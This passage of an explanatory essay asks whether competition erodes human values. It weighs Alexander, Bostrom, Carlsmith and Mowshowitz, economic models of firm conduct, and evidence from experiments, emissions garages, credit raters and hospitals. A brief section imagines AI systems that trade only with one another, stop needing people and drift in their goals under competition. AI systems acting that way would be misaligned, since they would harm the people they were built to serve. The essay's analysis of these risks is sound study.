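The calculation also assumes that the faster-growing side keeps everything it gains. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians in the United States who aim to have as many children as possible. They calculated that if they began as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be the majority within three generations. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores the children who leave. According to their own article, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults, although the movement hopes to do better. At that rate, only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, and without converts the group would shrink.

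Human values are hard to pass on exactly, which has protected societies from being taken over by whichever group breeds fastest. Copying a program also copies its goals, so selection among programs could be much more thorough than selection among people, unless the programs' owners kept changing the goals.

### An economy with nobody in it

If competition removed everything that did not help an actor win, it might eventually remove the actors' inner lives. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines uploads that can buy mental skills from specialists. An upload that is slow at arithmetic could hand all its sums to a better program, then do the same with planning, memory and judgement. It would work faster at each step, but the whole mind might eventually consist of bought-in parts, with nothing left that experiences anything.

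The resulting society could be rich and inventive, with science, trade and machines more complex than any that exist today. But if nothing in it were conscious, nobody would enjoy it. Alexander makes this the last stage of his own argument, after art, love and philosophy have disappeared.

Bostrom also describes a less extreme version in which the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Play, humour, music and friendship disappear because they take time away from work, and life becomes an endless effort to raise output by tiny amounts. He considers the reply that such things are useful because they let people show their talents to possible partners and allies. That may explain why they exist now, but minds that could inspect one another directly, or pay an auditor to do it, could prove their abilities using fewer resources.

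Both stories depend on whether a mind capable of complex planning must be conscious, and there is no accepted theory that answers this. If it must be, competition can't remove consciousness without also making the mind less capable. But competition might well remove consciousness if such a mind can be built without it and needs fewer resources that way.

### Whether good values can copy a winning strategy

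An actor that ultimately wants art or care could reinvest everything now, as its rivals do, and spend the proceeds on art or care later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to the idea that actors with good values can copy whatever works for others and so have no built-in disadvantage. If the assumption is true, patient actors with good values can keep pace with any rivals.

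In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several problems within this idea that people often treat as one. One is whether humans can compete as workers. He thinks that in the long run they cannot compete in almost any kind of work, but that this alone would not doom what they care about. When a parent hires a guard to protect a child, the guard's work serves the parent's purpose. AI systems might likewise do the work while people decide what it is for.

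That raises the separate difficulty of making an AI system pursue good aims at all. If doing so requires extra money or reduces performance, careful developers will be at a disadvantage. Researchers call the added expense or lost performance an alignment tax. Carlsmith asks what would remain of the problem if that tax fell to zero.

Multipolar traps would remain, such as an arms race that leaves two countries poorer and no safer. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about these cases, because every party would gain from agreeing to stop, and better technology may make such agreements easier to keep. He thinks Alexander's essay does not distinguish these traps clearly enough from a harder problem, in which good values lose even though nobody is wasting anything by their own standards.

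His example of the harder problem is an actor he compares to a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as it can. If it could burn everything in a new galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one, it would. An actor who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paper clips, would find that too wasteful. Two actors of this second kind could agree not to race, but the locust would have no reason to agree because it wants only to race.

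Carlsmith also lists more ordinary traits that put actors at a disadvantage against rivals who lack them. Some actors refuse to lie, steal, or use methods that cause great suffering. Some have fragile human bodies to protect. Others stop to think about whether they are making a mistake, or use resources to make sure that their successors will share their values.

These examples show that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail, but not how often. Carlsmith admits that he is free to choose the rival in each case, and an actor with bad values may well have handicaps of its own. The fastest to expand also might not win. If territory in space is easy to defend, a locust could not take what others already held. Carlsmith says he has met people who are confident that it is easy to defend, but he is not confident himself.

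He is also unsure how bleak a world of locusts would be. They would have to be very intelligent to build spacecraft and fight one another, and intelligence might bring consciousness and perhaps some kinds of cooperation. Still, he thinks the bad outcome is plausible enough that the best futures would probably need some limits on competition. He also thinks those limits could be dangerous.

### Competition also produced kindness

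People evolved through long and often brutal competition, yet they love their children, keep promises and help strangers. Evolution probably favoured such behaviour because groups whose members trusted one another could hunt, trade and defend themselves better. Similarly, a firm that cheats its customers may lose them. On this view, kindness can help competitors win, and even a ruthless economy might need it.

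Those who fear value erosion accept this history but doubt that it will repeat itself. People gain most from helping those who can return the favour or take revenge. They treat farm animals, which can do neither, far worse than they treat one another. A trait that spread because it was useful may weaken when it stops being useful. Some fish that settled in dark caves lost their eyes over many generations, probably in part because eyes used energy and no longer helped them.

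People also protect animals that are of no use to them, so concern for others can extend beyond the conditions that produced it. But this protection requires little sacrifice from most of its supporters, and it is weakest where it would require the most, as in the farming of chickens and pigs. So it is poor evidence about what would survive much harsher competition.

AI systems that traded with one another might well have to be honest to keep their trading partners. But they might no longer need people, as in Critch's production web. Whether they treated people well would then depend on the goals their developers had given them, and on whether competition changed those goals.

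## The view that competition is limited and usually does more good than harm

Critics of these arguments mostly accept that competition can spread practices nobody likes, but they doubt that it does so often or thoroughly enough to eliminate everything people value. Some think real markets leave firms plenty of freedom. Two economists have worked out conditions under which stronger competition does not change how well a firm behaves.

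### Why so much has survived

Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, goes through Alexander's examples and argues that they rarely end as badly as the theory predicts. Alexander imagined coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes unsuspecting customers ill, and he assumed they would use it. Mowshowitz replies that coffee is not regularly found to be poisoned. He adds that kingdoms do not reliably expand until they collapse, most countries keep military spending to a reasonable share of the economy, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike.

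*Perfect Competition* (2019) argues that real competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything people value except what helps competitors win, and people still have a great deal that they value.

Perfect competition is a textbook model in which many firms sell identical goods, everyone knows every price, transport is free and firms can enter or leave the market at will. The price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and a firm that spends money on anything else cannot recover it. Real markets rarely come close. *Imperfect Competition* (2019) reports that one brand of butter sold for $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 at three supermarkets a few blocks apart. Most shoppers want to buy everything in one trip, so the most expensive shop keeps its customers. Goods vary even more at a farmers' market, where a farmer with loyal customers can grow a favourite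 tomato even if another would be more profitable.

Mowshowitz accepts that a few markets are harsher than the textbook model. Firms may rush into a new market, each hoping to dominate it later, and then find that leaving is too expensive. His examples are ride-hailing and, at some times in the past, airlines. But he thinks people often see this kind of pressure where there is none. Someone who believes that every possible sacrifice is necessary may make sacrifices before any rival forces them to.

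He also thinks that sudden shocks protect those who keep something in reserve. Alexander's rats live on an island where nothing unexpected happens. In a real society, people who neglect their children's upbringing or let bridges decay may gain for a while, but they are unprepared for the next war or epidemic. Their institutions then collapse and are replaced by others.

Much of what people value has survived, which is good evidence that competition does not soon ruin everything. It is weaker evidence about the distant future, because Alexander's account also explains why values have survived so far. He and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how well those values are protected today, and much less about whether the protections could one day fail.

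### What perfect competition would leave

Mowshowitz's first premise overstates the economics. Perfect competition removes economic profit, which is what a firm earns beyond what its owner's money and time could earn elsewhere. It doesn't remove ordinary income or buyers' gains. In the pesticide example, the growers who switch earn 3 a unit at a price of 98. If they could earn the same in another trade, their economic profit is zero, but they can still live on the 3. A buyer who would have paid 150 for the crop is 52 better off and can spend the money on music.

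Competition limits what firms can spend on good causes, but it may leave more money with people who can spend it as they like. Brendan Long makes a similar objection in a comment on *Imperfect Competition*. He thinks the series confuses the profits of firms sheltered from competition with value in general. He argues that the world escaped the poverty of the early factories by producing more, not by competing less. Mowshowitz answers that an inefficient market can still allow some valuable things that an efficient one would eliminate. These might include the farmer's favourite tomato, if too few buyers would pay what it costs to grow.

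Workers can do well under perfect competition too, as long as firms need more of them than they can easily find. In Mowshowitz's bleakest case, where every market is perfectly competitive, wages fall at once to bare subsistence, but only because he assumes that labour can never run short. In rich countries, human labour has stayed scarce enough for wages to rise far above subsistence. Hanson's machine workers, which their owners could copy at will, would end that scarcity.

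### How people get out of traps

Competitors can often change the rules they compete under. In another of Alexander's examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, each farm earns $700, but a farmer who secretly switches the filter off earns $999.

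The farmers will still be neighbours next month, so they can punish cheating. If the others switch off their own filters for good in response, the cheat gains $299 once and then loses $700 every month. That is a bad bargain for anyone who values a dollar next month at more than about 30 cents today. But the threat is clumsy, because carrying it out would also ruin the other 999 farmers.

A contract works better. The farmers could sign one that takes effect only when all 1,000 have signed, so nobody risks paying for a filter alone. If a court can catch every cheat, a fine of $300 a month is enough to remove the gain from cheating.

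If farmers care a little about each other's losses, a smaller fine is enough to deter cheating. A farmer who cheats costs the others a total of $999 a month. If he minds their losses 5 per cent as much as his own, he counts this as about $50, so a fine of $250 would now deter him. Without a fine, he would have to mind their losses about 30 per cent as much as his own, so modest concern alone would not save this lake.

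One stubborn farmer can still block a contract that requires every signature, or demand money for signing. The pottery owners of 1864 had a similar problem and asked Parliament for help because only some of them would have kept to an agreement. A law that makes the lake common property and sets rules for everyone who uses it avoids this problem.

These remedies only work if the same people keep dealing with one another and can find out who cheats. They also work best when the competitors themselves suffer from the harm they cause. For example, fish farmers whose waste harmed only a village downstream would gain nothing by signing a contract.

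### Why fiercer competition may change nothing

Even where a harmful practice persists, competition may not be the cause. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, show that under certain conditions a monopolist behaves no better than a firm with many rivals. Suppose one person owned all the farms in the pesticide example and would give up only 1 a unit to avoid the dangerous product. This owner would also switch to it, because doing so saves 5. A monopolist would keep much or all of the saving, whereas competing growers end up passing it on to buyers, but each unit of the crop does the same harm in both cases.

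The same reasoning applies when customers want the bad conduct. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, many of whom want addictive painkillers that would harm them in the long run. Suppose also that slightly stricter prescribing puts patients off as much as a fee increase of 1 would. If competition is weak, 10 patients leave. The clinic makes 100 on each patient, so it loses 1,000 by prescribing more strictly.

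If more clinics open nearby, the same strictness might drive away 100 patients, which is the effect people have in mind when they blame competition. But the rivals have also forced fees down, and the clinic now makes only 10 on each patient. The strictness therefore costs it 1,000, as before.

The two figures match because the clinic can choose its fee. It will raise the fee until charging everyone 1 more, which brings in 1,000, only just makes up for the profit lost on patients who leave. If ten times as many patients would leave, the profit on each must be a tenth as large, so the clinic loses the same amount by being strict. The benefit to its patients has not changed either, so an owner who was willing to be strict before should still be willing.

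Dewatripont and Tirole prove this for a much wider range of cases. Let *a* measure how well a firm behaves. Each unit costs the firm c(a) to produce, and better conduct makes the product worth φ(a) less to a buyer. (If buyers like good conduct, φ falls as *a* rises.) Each unit also brings a benefit to society of W(a), and the owner gives this benefit a weight of α compared with profit. Buyers respond to the net price, p̂, which is the price in money plus φ(a), and they buy D(p̂) units. In the simplest version, the owner wants to make this as large as possible:

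[p̂ − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)] × D(p̂)

Whatever net price the firm chooses, its best conduct is the level of *a* that makes the bracket largest. That level satisfies:

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The prime marks mean the change from behaving slightly better. The left side is the change in the moral satisfaction the owner gets from each unit, and the right side is the change in the unit's cost. D, which describes how readily customers go elsewhere, no longer appears. Competition affects the firm only through D, so it has no effect on conduct.

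The result also undermines the excuse that someone else would supply the drugs anyway. A clinic that becomes stricter can lower its fee enough to keep its patients, so no other clinic steps in to supply them. The equation stays the same even if the owner cares about harm across the whole industry, because rivals sell as much as before.

The result is about the harm per unit, not total harm. If competition lowers prices and people buy more of a harmful product, total harm can rise even though no firm behaves worse. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that the case for more competition becomes less clear when buying nothing would do less harm than buying from any firm.

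### Where the result fails

The proof assumes that firms can change their prices. If a government fixes the clinic's fee so that it always makes 50 on each patient, being stricter costs it 500 in the quiet market and 5,000 in the competitive one. The clinic cannot attract patients with a lower fee, so it competes by prescribing more freely. In this case the critics of competition are right. But if patients preferred careful doctors, competition at a fixed fee would make doctors more careful.

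A second assumption is that the cost of good conduct and the owner's concern both rise in proportion to sales. Some owners instead follow a rule, and would feel as guilty about one dangerous sale as about a million. If competition makes such an owner's firm larger, the profit from breaking the rule grows while the guilt stays the same, so conduct gets worse. If new firms divide the same number of customers, each has less to gain from breaking the rule, so conduct improves.

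The most important exception for the argument about AI is firms that can't afford to keep to their own standards, such as a grower who uses a safer pesticide at a loss until the money runs out. Non-profit organisations are in much the same position because they have no profit to sacrifice.

Dewatripont and Tirole show that in markets where customers gain from bad conduct, every firm's behaviour moves towards that of the least scrupulous one as competition becomes intense. A market made up entirely of non-profits might behave in the best way for society until a single profit-seeking firm entered it. Dewatripont and Tirole cite research consistent with this prediction, which found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave financial results more weight when setting managers' pay and deciding which managers to replace. They conclude that governments should protect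 non-profits from for-profit rivals rather than weaken competition in general.

A firm can keep its scruples even here if someone else bears the cost. Some people accept lower wages to work for a decent firm, and some investors accept lower returns to fund one. This reduces the firm's costs, so it can behave better without charging more.

Shleifer's account of the short run, in which owners care less about decent conduct as their income falls, seems to contradict the main result. The two differ on whether extra profit matters more to a poorer owner. Dewatripont and Tirole assume it matters equally to rich and poor, so giving up 5 a unit is the same sacrifice for a grower who earns 13 as for one who earns 8. On Shleifer's view, the grower might give up as much as 6 to behave decently when earning 13, but only 4 when earning 8. His view probably fits a family that lives off one farm, while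 Dewatripont and Tirole's fits an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies and would hardly notice if one became less profitable.

### Whether growth makes firms behave better

Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run, although he does not expect public opinion to save decent firms in time. He argues that competition leads firms to innovate, which makes societies richer, and that richer people pay more for ethical conduct, both as shoppers and through governments that can enforce the law. Citing the economist Benjamin Friedman, he adds that moral views change as societies grow richer, with loyalty to one's own group giving way to a wider concern for others.

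Shleifer is pessimistic about the short run and optimistic about the long run because he assumes that people are more willing to give up money to behave decently when they have more of it. Competition may cut the incomes of owners in one industry this year and still raise most people's incomes over several decades. Shleifer does not estimate the size of either effect. The second is slow, since average income takes about 35 years to double if it grows by 2 per cent a year.

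The argument also depends on the new wealth reaching people who would spend it on better conduct. In the past, most people got their share through wages, which might not rise if AI did more of the work. For example, ten households might earn 100 each before AI doubles their total income from 1,000 to 2,000, with all of the extra going to the one household that owns the machines. That household could easily pay more for food from careful farms, but it eats no more than the others. The other nine can afford no more than before, so most of the food market stays the same even though average income has doubled.

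Shleifer's argument could still work if people received the gains through something other than wages. They could own capital, as in Hanson's model, or receive money raised by taxing the machines' owners, and those taxes could also pay for more inspectors. When wages rose with output, growth may have improved conduct almost automatically. Without that link, improvement would depend on who owned the machines and on whether voters could still make a government act, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could.

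### How those who fear AI reply

People who expect competition to erode human values can accept nearly everything these critics say about the past. They reply that the protections depend on firms having slack and on change being slow, and that advanced AI could remove both.

Mowshowitz concedes part of this. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* he says people's record of resisting ruin would not protect them from AGI or any other very powerful system that pursued a single goal. In *Imperfect Competition* he imagines a world where transport is almost free, shoppers know far more about what they buy, and robots make food from standard recipes. The expensive supermarket and the farmer with a favourite tomato would lose the protection they have now. He calls such a world possible but says many obstacles remain.

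The other protections take time. Fish farmers have to notice the pollution, work out who is causing it, and agree on a contract or persuade a government to act. They can take a year to do this if the lake will recover. If a harmful practice spread through an industry in weeks, and firms could not easily abandon it afterwards, the farmers might reach their agreement too late.

Fast change could also help, if Mowshowitz is right about shocks. A firm that had cut every reserve to beat its rivals would struggle when a new technology disrupted its business, and a more cautious firm might outlast it. In *Perfect Competition* he worries more about a highly advanced world that has stopped changing, where shocks may no longer occur and nobody would gain by keeping anything in reserve. Rapid change might lead to such a world, but nobody knows how long the change would last or what would survive it.

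Dewatripont and Tirole's result is less reassuring than it first seems, because it takes the owners' scruples as given. Hendrycks argues that selection changes the mix of competitors over time, as the less scrupulous ones grow faster. The exception for firms that cannot afford their standards also suggests that one ruthless newcomer could be enough to undermine the result, provided it could expand to serve the whole market. A company run by AI systems might expand that far unusually quickly. It would also have few or no human workers willing to take lower pay in return for decent conduct, so the pressure to behave well would have to come from customers, investors or the law.

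## Whether competition makes firms behave worse

Economic theory doesn't settle whether competition makes firms behave worse. Shleifer expects competition to worsen conduct in the short run, while Dewatripont and Tirole expect no effect under certain conditions. Researchers have tested for an effect in small laboratory markets with volunteers, and by comparing real firms that face many rivals with those that face few.

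### Trading the life of a mouse

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. If a participant refused the money, the researchers bought the mouse and looked after it.

Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let the mouse die, and 46 per cent (57 of 124) took the money. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72 per cent of the sellers (26 of 36) were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. In a third version, nine sellers faced seven buyers. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) puts the share of willing sellers in this version at 76 per cent and the average price of a mouse's life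 at €5.10. When the choice was not a moral one, deciding alone or in a market made little difference.

Only the version with nine sellers involves competition, because when two people bargain with each other, neither can lose the deal to a rival. Adding rivals raised the share of sellers willing to make the deal by only about four percentage points. The price also fell, but that doesn't prove the sellers had come to care less about mice. There were fewer buyers than sellers, so a seller who held out for €10 might get nothing, and one who settled for €5 may have been willing to take €5 all along.

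In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014), Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann question whether the experiment had anything to do with markets. They point out that shoppers rarely haggle. Someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate sees two prices and decides alone, much like the participants who could take €10 or leave it. On that reading, those participants were the ones in a market, and they behaved better than the participants who bargained.

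Breyer and Weimann also compared how many mice died. About 46 per cent died when people decided alone and 48 per cent when they bargained, which is hardly a difference. Falk and Szech replied that if people's morals had stayed the same, only 21 per cent (46 per cent of 46 per cent) should have died in the bargaining version, because two people had to agree. Breyer and Weimann answered that a person who wants €15 can still strike a deal with one who will take €5. They are right that 21 per cent is too low, but they don't work out what the figure should be, so the death rates are little evidence on whether bargaining changed people's morals.

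Their most damaging objection is that the experiment changed several things at once. Participants who bargained also shared responsibility with a partner and played ten rounds instead of one. Only one of the ten rounds, chosen at random, counted, so each agreement had a one in ten chance of taking effect.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the number of rounds separately. They put 604 people in Zurich into pairs. Each pair either shared 20 Swiss francs or had the researchers give 60 francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62, all but one expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate. The table gives the share willing to accept 10 francs or less.

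| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The gap between the top left and bottom right figures is almost the same as in the mouse experiment, but nearly all of it comes from the number of rounds. The remaining five-point difference between the two ten-round groups is small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the effect of repetition is arithmetic, because both experiments judged people by their worst round. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of giving in each round has a 40 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median instead, the shares were 57.1 per cent for those who decided alone and 56.6 per cent for those who bargained. Both are above 42 per cent, so repetition seems to have had some effect of its own. Perhaps people who had refused the money in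 one round felt entitled to take it in another.

After the Zurich experiment, the best evidence that bargaining itself corrupts people no longer holds. The experiment had no version with more sellers than buyers, so it doesn't show how competition among sellers affects their behavior.

### Forty-five experiments at once

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams around the world to design their own online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams sent in designs. The organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. The 18,123 participants, about 400 in each design, were randomly assigned to compete or not.

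In one design, people solved puzzles for 10 pence each and reported their own scores. Those who competed got another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, people moved sliders on a screen, and the best of 25 competitors won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Giving less did not improve anyone's chance of winning, so this design tested whether competing leaves people less generous afterwards.

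Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.022 to 0.147. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If half of the people who do not compete met some standard of honesty, an effect of this size would mean that about 47 per cent of those who compete met it. The effect is less than half the size of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

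The effect also depended heavily on the design. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Four designs gave strong evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one gave strong evidence that it made them behave better. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design picked at random could easily have given any result from 0.48 worse to 0.31 better. A single experiment, such as the well-known one with mice, therefore provides little evidence about competition in general.

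Before the experiments ran, each team rated the quality of ten other designs. The better-rated half showed no clear effect of competition, while the other half showed some evidence of harm. This is only weak evidence that better designs show no effect, because splitting the data makes each half less precise and the ratings had no clear relation to the results across all 45 designs. In four designs, people dropped out of one group more than the other. Without those four, the average effect shrinks to between 0.06 and 0.07.

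The comparison more relevant to the argument about firms is between the 26 designs in which bad behaviour helped a person win, as with the inflated puzzle scores, and the 19 in which it did not. The pesticide example suggests there should be much more harm in the 26. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference, but they had too few designs to rule one out.

These experiments measure whether competing changes a person's behaviour over a few minutes, with pennies or a few pounds at stake. Nobody in them runs a business that could fail, so they miss the most direct way for a harmful practice to spread, which is for firms that avoid it to go bankrupt. Competition could have a tiny effect on individuals and still have a large effect on an industry, but only studies of real firms can show whether it does.

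### When the customer wants the rule broken

In parts of the United States, car owners must have their cars' emissions tested at a private garage of their choice. The owner wants the car to pass, but a dirty car harms everyone who breathes the air. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

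Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A high pass rate alone could have an innocent explanation, such as newer cars in districts with many garages. Bennett and colleagues argue that this kind of corruption is worst where rules restrict competition on price. Dewatripont and Tirole's reassuring result also fails there, because a garage that cannot attract drivers with a lower fee can still attract them with an easier test.

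Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its bonds. The company usually pays for the grade and wants a high one. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that accurate ratings have few supporters even among investors, who dislike seeing bonds they own downgraded.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated credit ratings, and politicians and regulators called for more competition. A third agency, Fitch, then became a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Those ratings also became less accurate at predicting which companies would default, and they matched bond yields less closely. (Investors demand a higher yield, or return, from a riskier company.) If companies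 had just become safer, ratings would have risen without becoming less accurate.

This does not prove that competition was responsible, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were becoming harder to rate. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reexamined Fitch's effect with this possibility in mind. Agencies also have a reason to be strict, since their ratings lose their value once investors stop believing them. The case is therefore less settled than the one about garages.

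### When the customer can see the difference

Competition can also punish misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises research finding that companies do worse in their markets after misbehaving, but that the effect is significant only for those facing competitive pressure. Customers who learn of a scandal can leave only if they have another company to buy from. Companies under more competitive pressure also tended to spend more on safety, have fewer injuries and tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals.

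Other work on injuries points the opposite way. The economists Clay McManus and Georg Schaur found that when imports from China grew, injury rates rose in competing American industries, particularly at smaller workplaces. Both findings may be right, because a large company with a public reputation loses customers if its workers get hurt, whereas hardly anyone who buys a bolt knows which small factory made it. Shleifer similarly wrote that protest would work on Nike but not on its subcontractors.

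English hospitals offer a useful comparison because the government changed how they compete. In the 1990s they competed for contracts on price as well as service. Carol Propper and her colleagues found that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more patients died after heart attacks. Buyers could see the waiting times, but nobody published the death rates then. From 2006 the government fixed the price of each treatment and let patients choose their hospital, with more information about quality. Death rates then fell faster where hospitals had more rivals.

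Both the garages and the later English hospitals faced limits on competing by price, yet more rivals made the garages worse and the hospitals better. This is probably because patients want to survive, while drivers want a certificate. When firms cannot compete on price, they compete on whatever customers want and can see, so the effect on everyone else depends on what that is. When they can compete on price, as the hospitals did in the 1990s, they have a reason to spend less on whatever customers cannot see.

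### Which misconduct survives in which markets

That explanation leaves out the number of firms, which has no simple relation to misconduct. Britain had 6,619 active sellers of payment protection insurance in 2008, and their sales to people who did not need it or could not use it led to a scandal that cost tens of billions of pounds. Only 7 to 18 banks set LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worldwide, and some of them manipulated it. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) gives both examples and a model to explain them.

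In the model, firms set their prices and customers choose between them. Each firm then decides in secret how much to cheat, and a regulator may catch it and take part of its profit. Suppose a firm makes an honest profit of m on each sale and can gain a further y by cheating. Let k be the share of profit it expects to forfeit for each pound of cheating, and g the guilt its owner feels about each pound, measured in money. The owner's gain from each sale is then:

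(m + y)(1 − ky) − gy

This is largest when:

y = ½ × [(1 − g)/k − m]

If the result is negative, the firm does not cheat. Suppose guilt is 0.4 and the firm expects to lose 2 per cent of its profit for each pound of cheating. A firm that makes £30 on each sale honestly will not cheat, one that makes £20 will cheat by £5, and one that makes £10 will cheat by £10.

The number of customers does not appear in the formula. If a new rival takes half of a firm's customers and prices stay the same, the gain from cheating, the guilt and the expected fine all halve, so the firm's conduct does not change. Thanassoulis therefore disagrees with Shleifer's claim that lower profits by themselves make owners less ethical. Conduct depends on the profit on each sale, because a firm that earns a lot on each honest sale has more to lose if the regulator catches it cheating.

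In most markets, which Thanassoulis calls mass markets, new rivals push prices down, so profit on each sale falls and cheating rises. He gives financial advice as an example. In niche markets, however, a firm that loses its less committed customers to rivals may raise its price and earn more from the loyal ones. For example, hundreds of American banks have issued credit cards while charging interest far above their own cost of borrowing. Competition in a niche market therefore reduces cheating, because it raises profit on each sale.

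The other distinction is between two kinds of guilt. An owner who weighs consequences feels worse the more customers suffer, as in the formula. But some acts provoke immediate disgust, and the owner then feels the same guilt however often he or she does them, like the rule-following owners Dewatripont and Tirole describe. Thanassoulis gives the example of laundering money for drug dealers. When there are many firms, each has too little to gain from such an act, so they stay honest. The model's predictions for customers who are not too wary are as follows.

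| Kind of guilt and market | Few firms | A moderate number | Many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the harm, mass market | Honest | Depends on the number | Misconduct |
| Grows with the harm, niche market | Misconduct | Depends on the number | Honest |
| Same for any amount, mass market | Honest | Honest or misconduct | Honest |
| Same for any amount, niche market | Misconduct | Honest or misconduct | Honest |

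The growers in the pesticide example fit the first row because they sell identical crops, new rivals lower the price, and the harm is gradual and out of sight. If AI tools let buyers compare every product, as AI Impacts imagines, the tools might turn niche markets into mass markets and make the conditions in that row more common.

Competition in such a market can leave even its customers worse off. In the example above, a price cut of £10 leads the firm to cheat by another £5. If each pound gained by cheating costs the customer £3, the customer saves £10 and loses £15. Customers also gain from having more firms to choose from, so they can end up better or worse off overall.

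Misconduct is most likely to last when it does moderate harm and few customers suspect it. If all customers expect firms to cheat, and each pound a firm gains by cheating costs customers at least £2, they distrust low prices so much that the cheating cannot last. If only one customer in four is wary, the harm has to reach £8 per pound gained before firms stop cheating.

In the model, good behaviour can also spread. Suppose two firms share a mass market and one becomes more scrupulous. It cheats less, so its costs rise and it raises its price. The other firm can then raise its own price and earn more on each sale. It now has more to lose from a fine, so it cheats less too. Thanassoulis cites research that found corruption among local firms fell when multinational companies entered a country. Hendrycks expects competition to spread the conduct of the least scrupulous firm, but under these conditions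 a more scrupulous firm can also improve its rival's conduct.

Thanassoulis finds some support for the predictions in other research. More competition was associated with more fake online reviews and more tax avoidance by Chinese companies. Industrial pollution and earnings manipulation were most common at middling levels of competition, as in the third row of the table. But nobody measured which kind of guilt the owners of polluting factories felt, and Thanassoulis admits that sorting real misconduct into the two kinds is guesswork. With four patterns to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits once the results are known. A stronger test would classify the misconduct and the market before new firms arrived, then measure how the misconduct changed.

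### What the comparison should be

The studies of garages and rating agencies support the claim that competition can spread practices that harm others, and evidence from the early years of hospital competition suggests it can even cause deaths. This evidence does not support the broader claim that more competition makes firms behave worse everywhere. Competition did the most harm where customers gained from the misconduct or could not see it. More competition seems to have helped where customers could see quality and had no cheaper option.

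Competition is to blame only if there would be less harm without it, and a monopolist may behave no better. The LIBOR misconduct arose among a few banks, without pressure from thousands of rivals. Even for credit ratings, Becker and Milbourn compared a market of three agencies with one of two, and their results do not show that the two older agencies had been doing the job well.

Better data could settle much of this. Most records of misconduct list only the firms that got caught, and inspectors may visit a crowded industry more often, or visit each firm in it less often. Measuring the harm directly would help, for example by stopping cars at random and testing those that had recently passed an emissions test. If a government opened new test stations in districts chosen by lottery, researchers could compare exhaust from cars there and elsewhere without worrying that the districts had differed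 from the start.

Researchers would also have to follow individual firms for years, including those that close, because they cannot tell from industry averages whether firms changed their behavior or were driven out. If existing garages become more lenient when a rival opens, competition is changing how owners behave. If each garage stays as strict as before but the strict ones go out of business, competition is selecting for lenient garages, and an owner's good intentions would not protect anyone for long. Critics and defenders of competition disagree largely about how often this selection happens.

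## Whether AI makes competition harsher

The studies of garages, hospitals and credit ratings cover markets in which people did the buying and set the prices. The argument about AI also depends on the prediction that AI will make competition more intense. AI could do this by helping buyers find the cheapest seller, or by helping sellers find profitable ways to mislead buyers. It could also make competition less intense if the programs that set prices learn to stop undercutting one another.

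### When buyers can compare every price

In the first example from AI Impacts, better price comparison removes the slack that lets firms treat their workers well. How much more a firm can charge than its rivals depends on its price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in its sales when it alone raises its price by 1 per cent. Suppose a firm charges 2 per cent more to pay its workers better, or 6 per cent more so that a manager can approve every order. If the elasticity stays the same over the whole increase, the firm loses the following share of its sales.

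| Elasticity | Price 2 per cent higher | Price 6 per cent higher |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4% | 11% |
| −5 | 9% | 25% |
| −25 | 39% | 77% |

Elasticity also affects how much slack a firm has to begin with. For a firm that sells one product, the most profitable margin, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign). The margin is 50 per cent at an elasticity of −2 and 4 per cent at −25.

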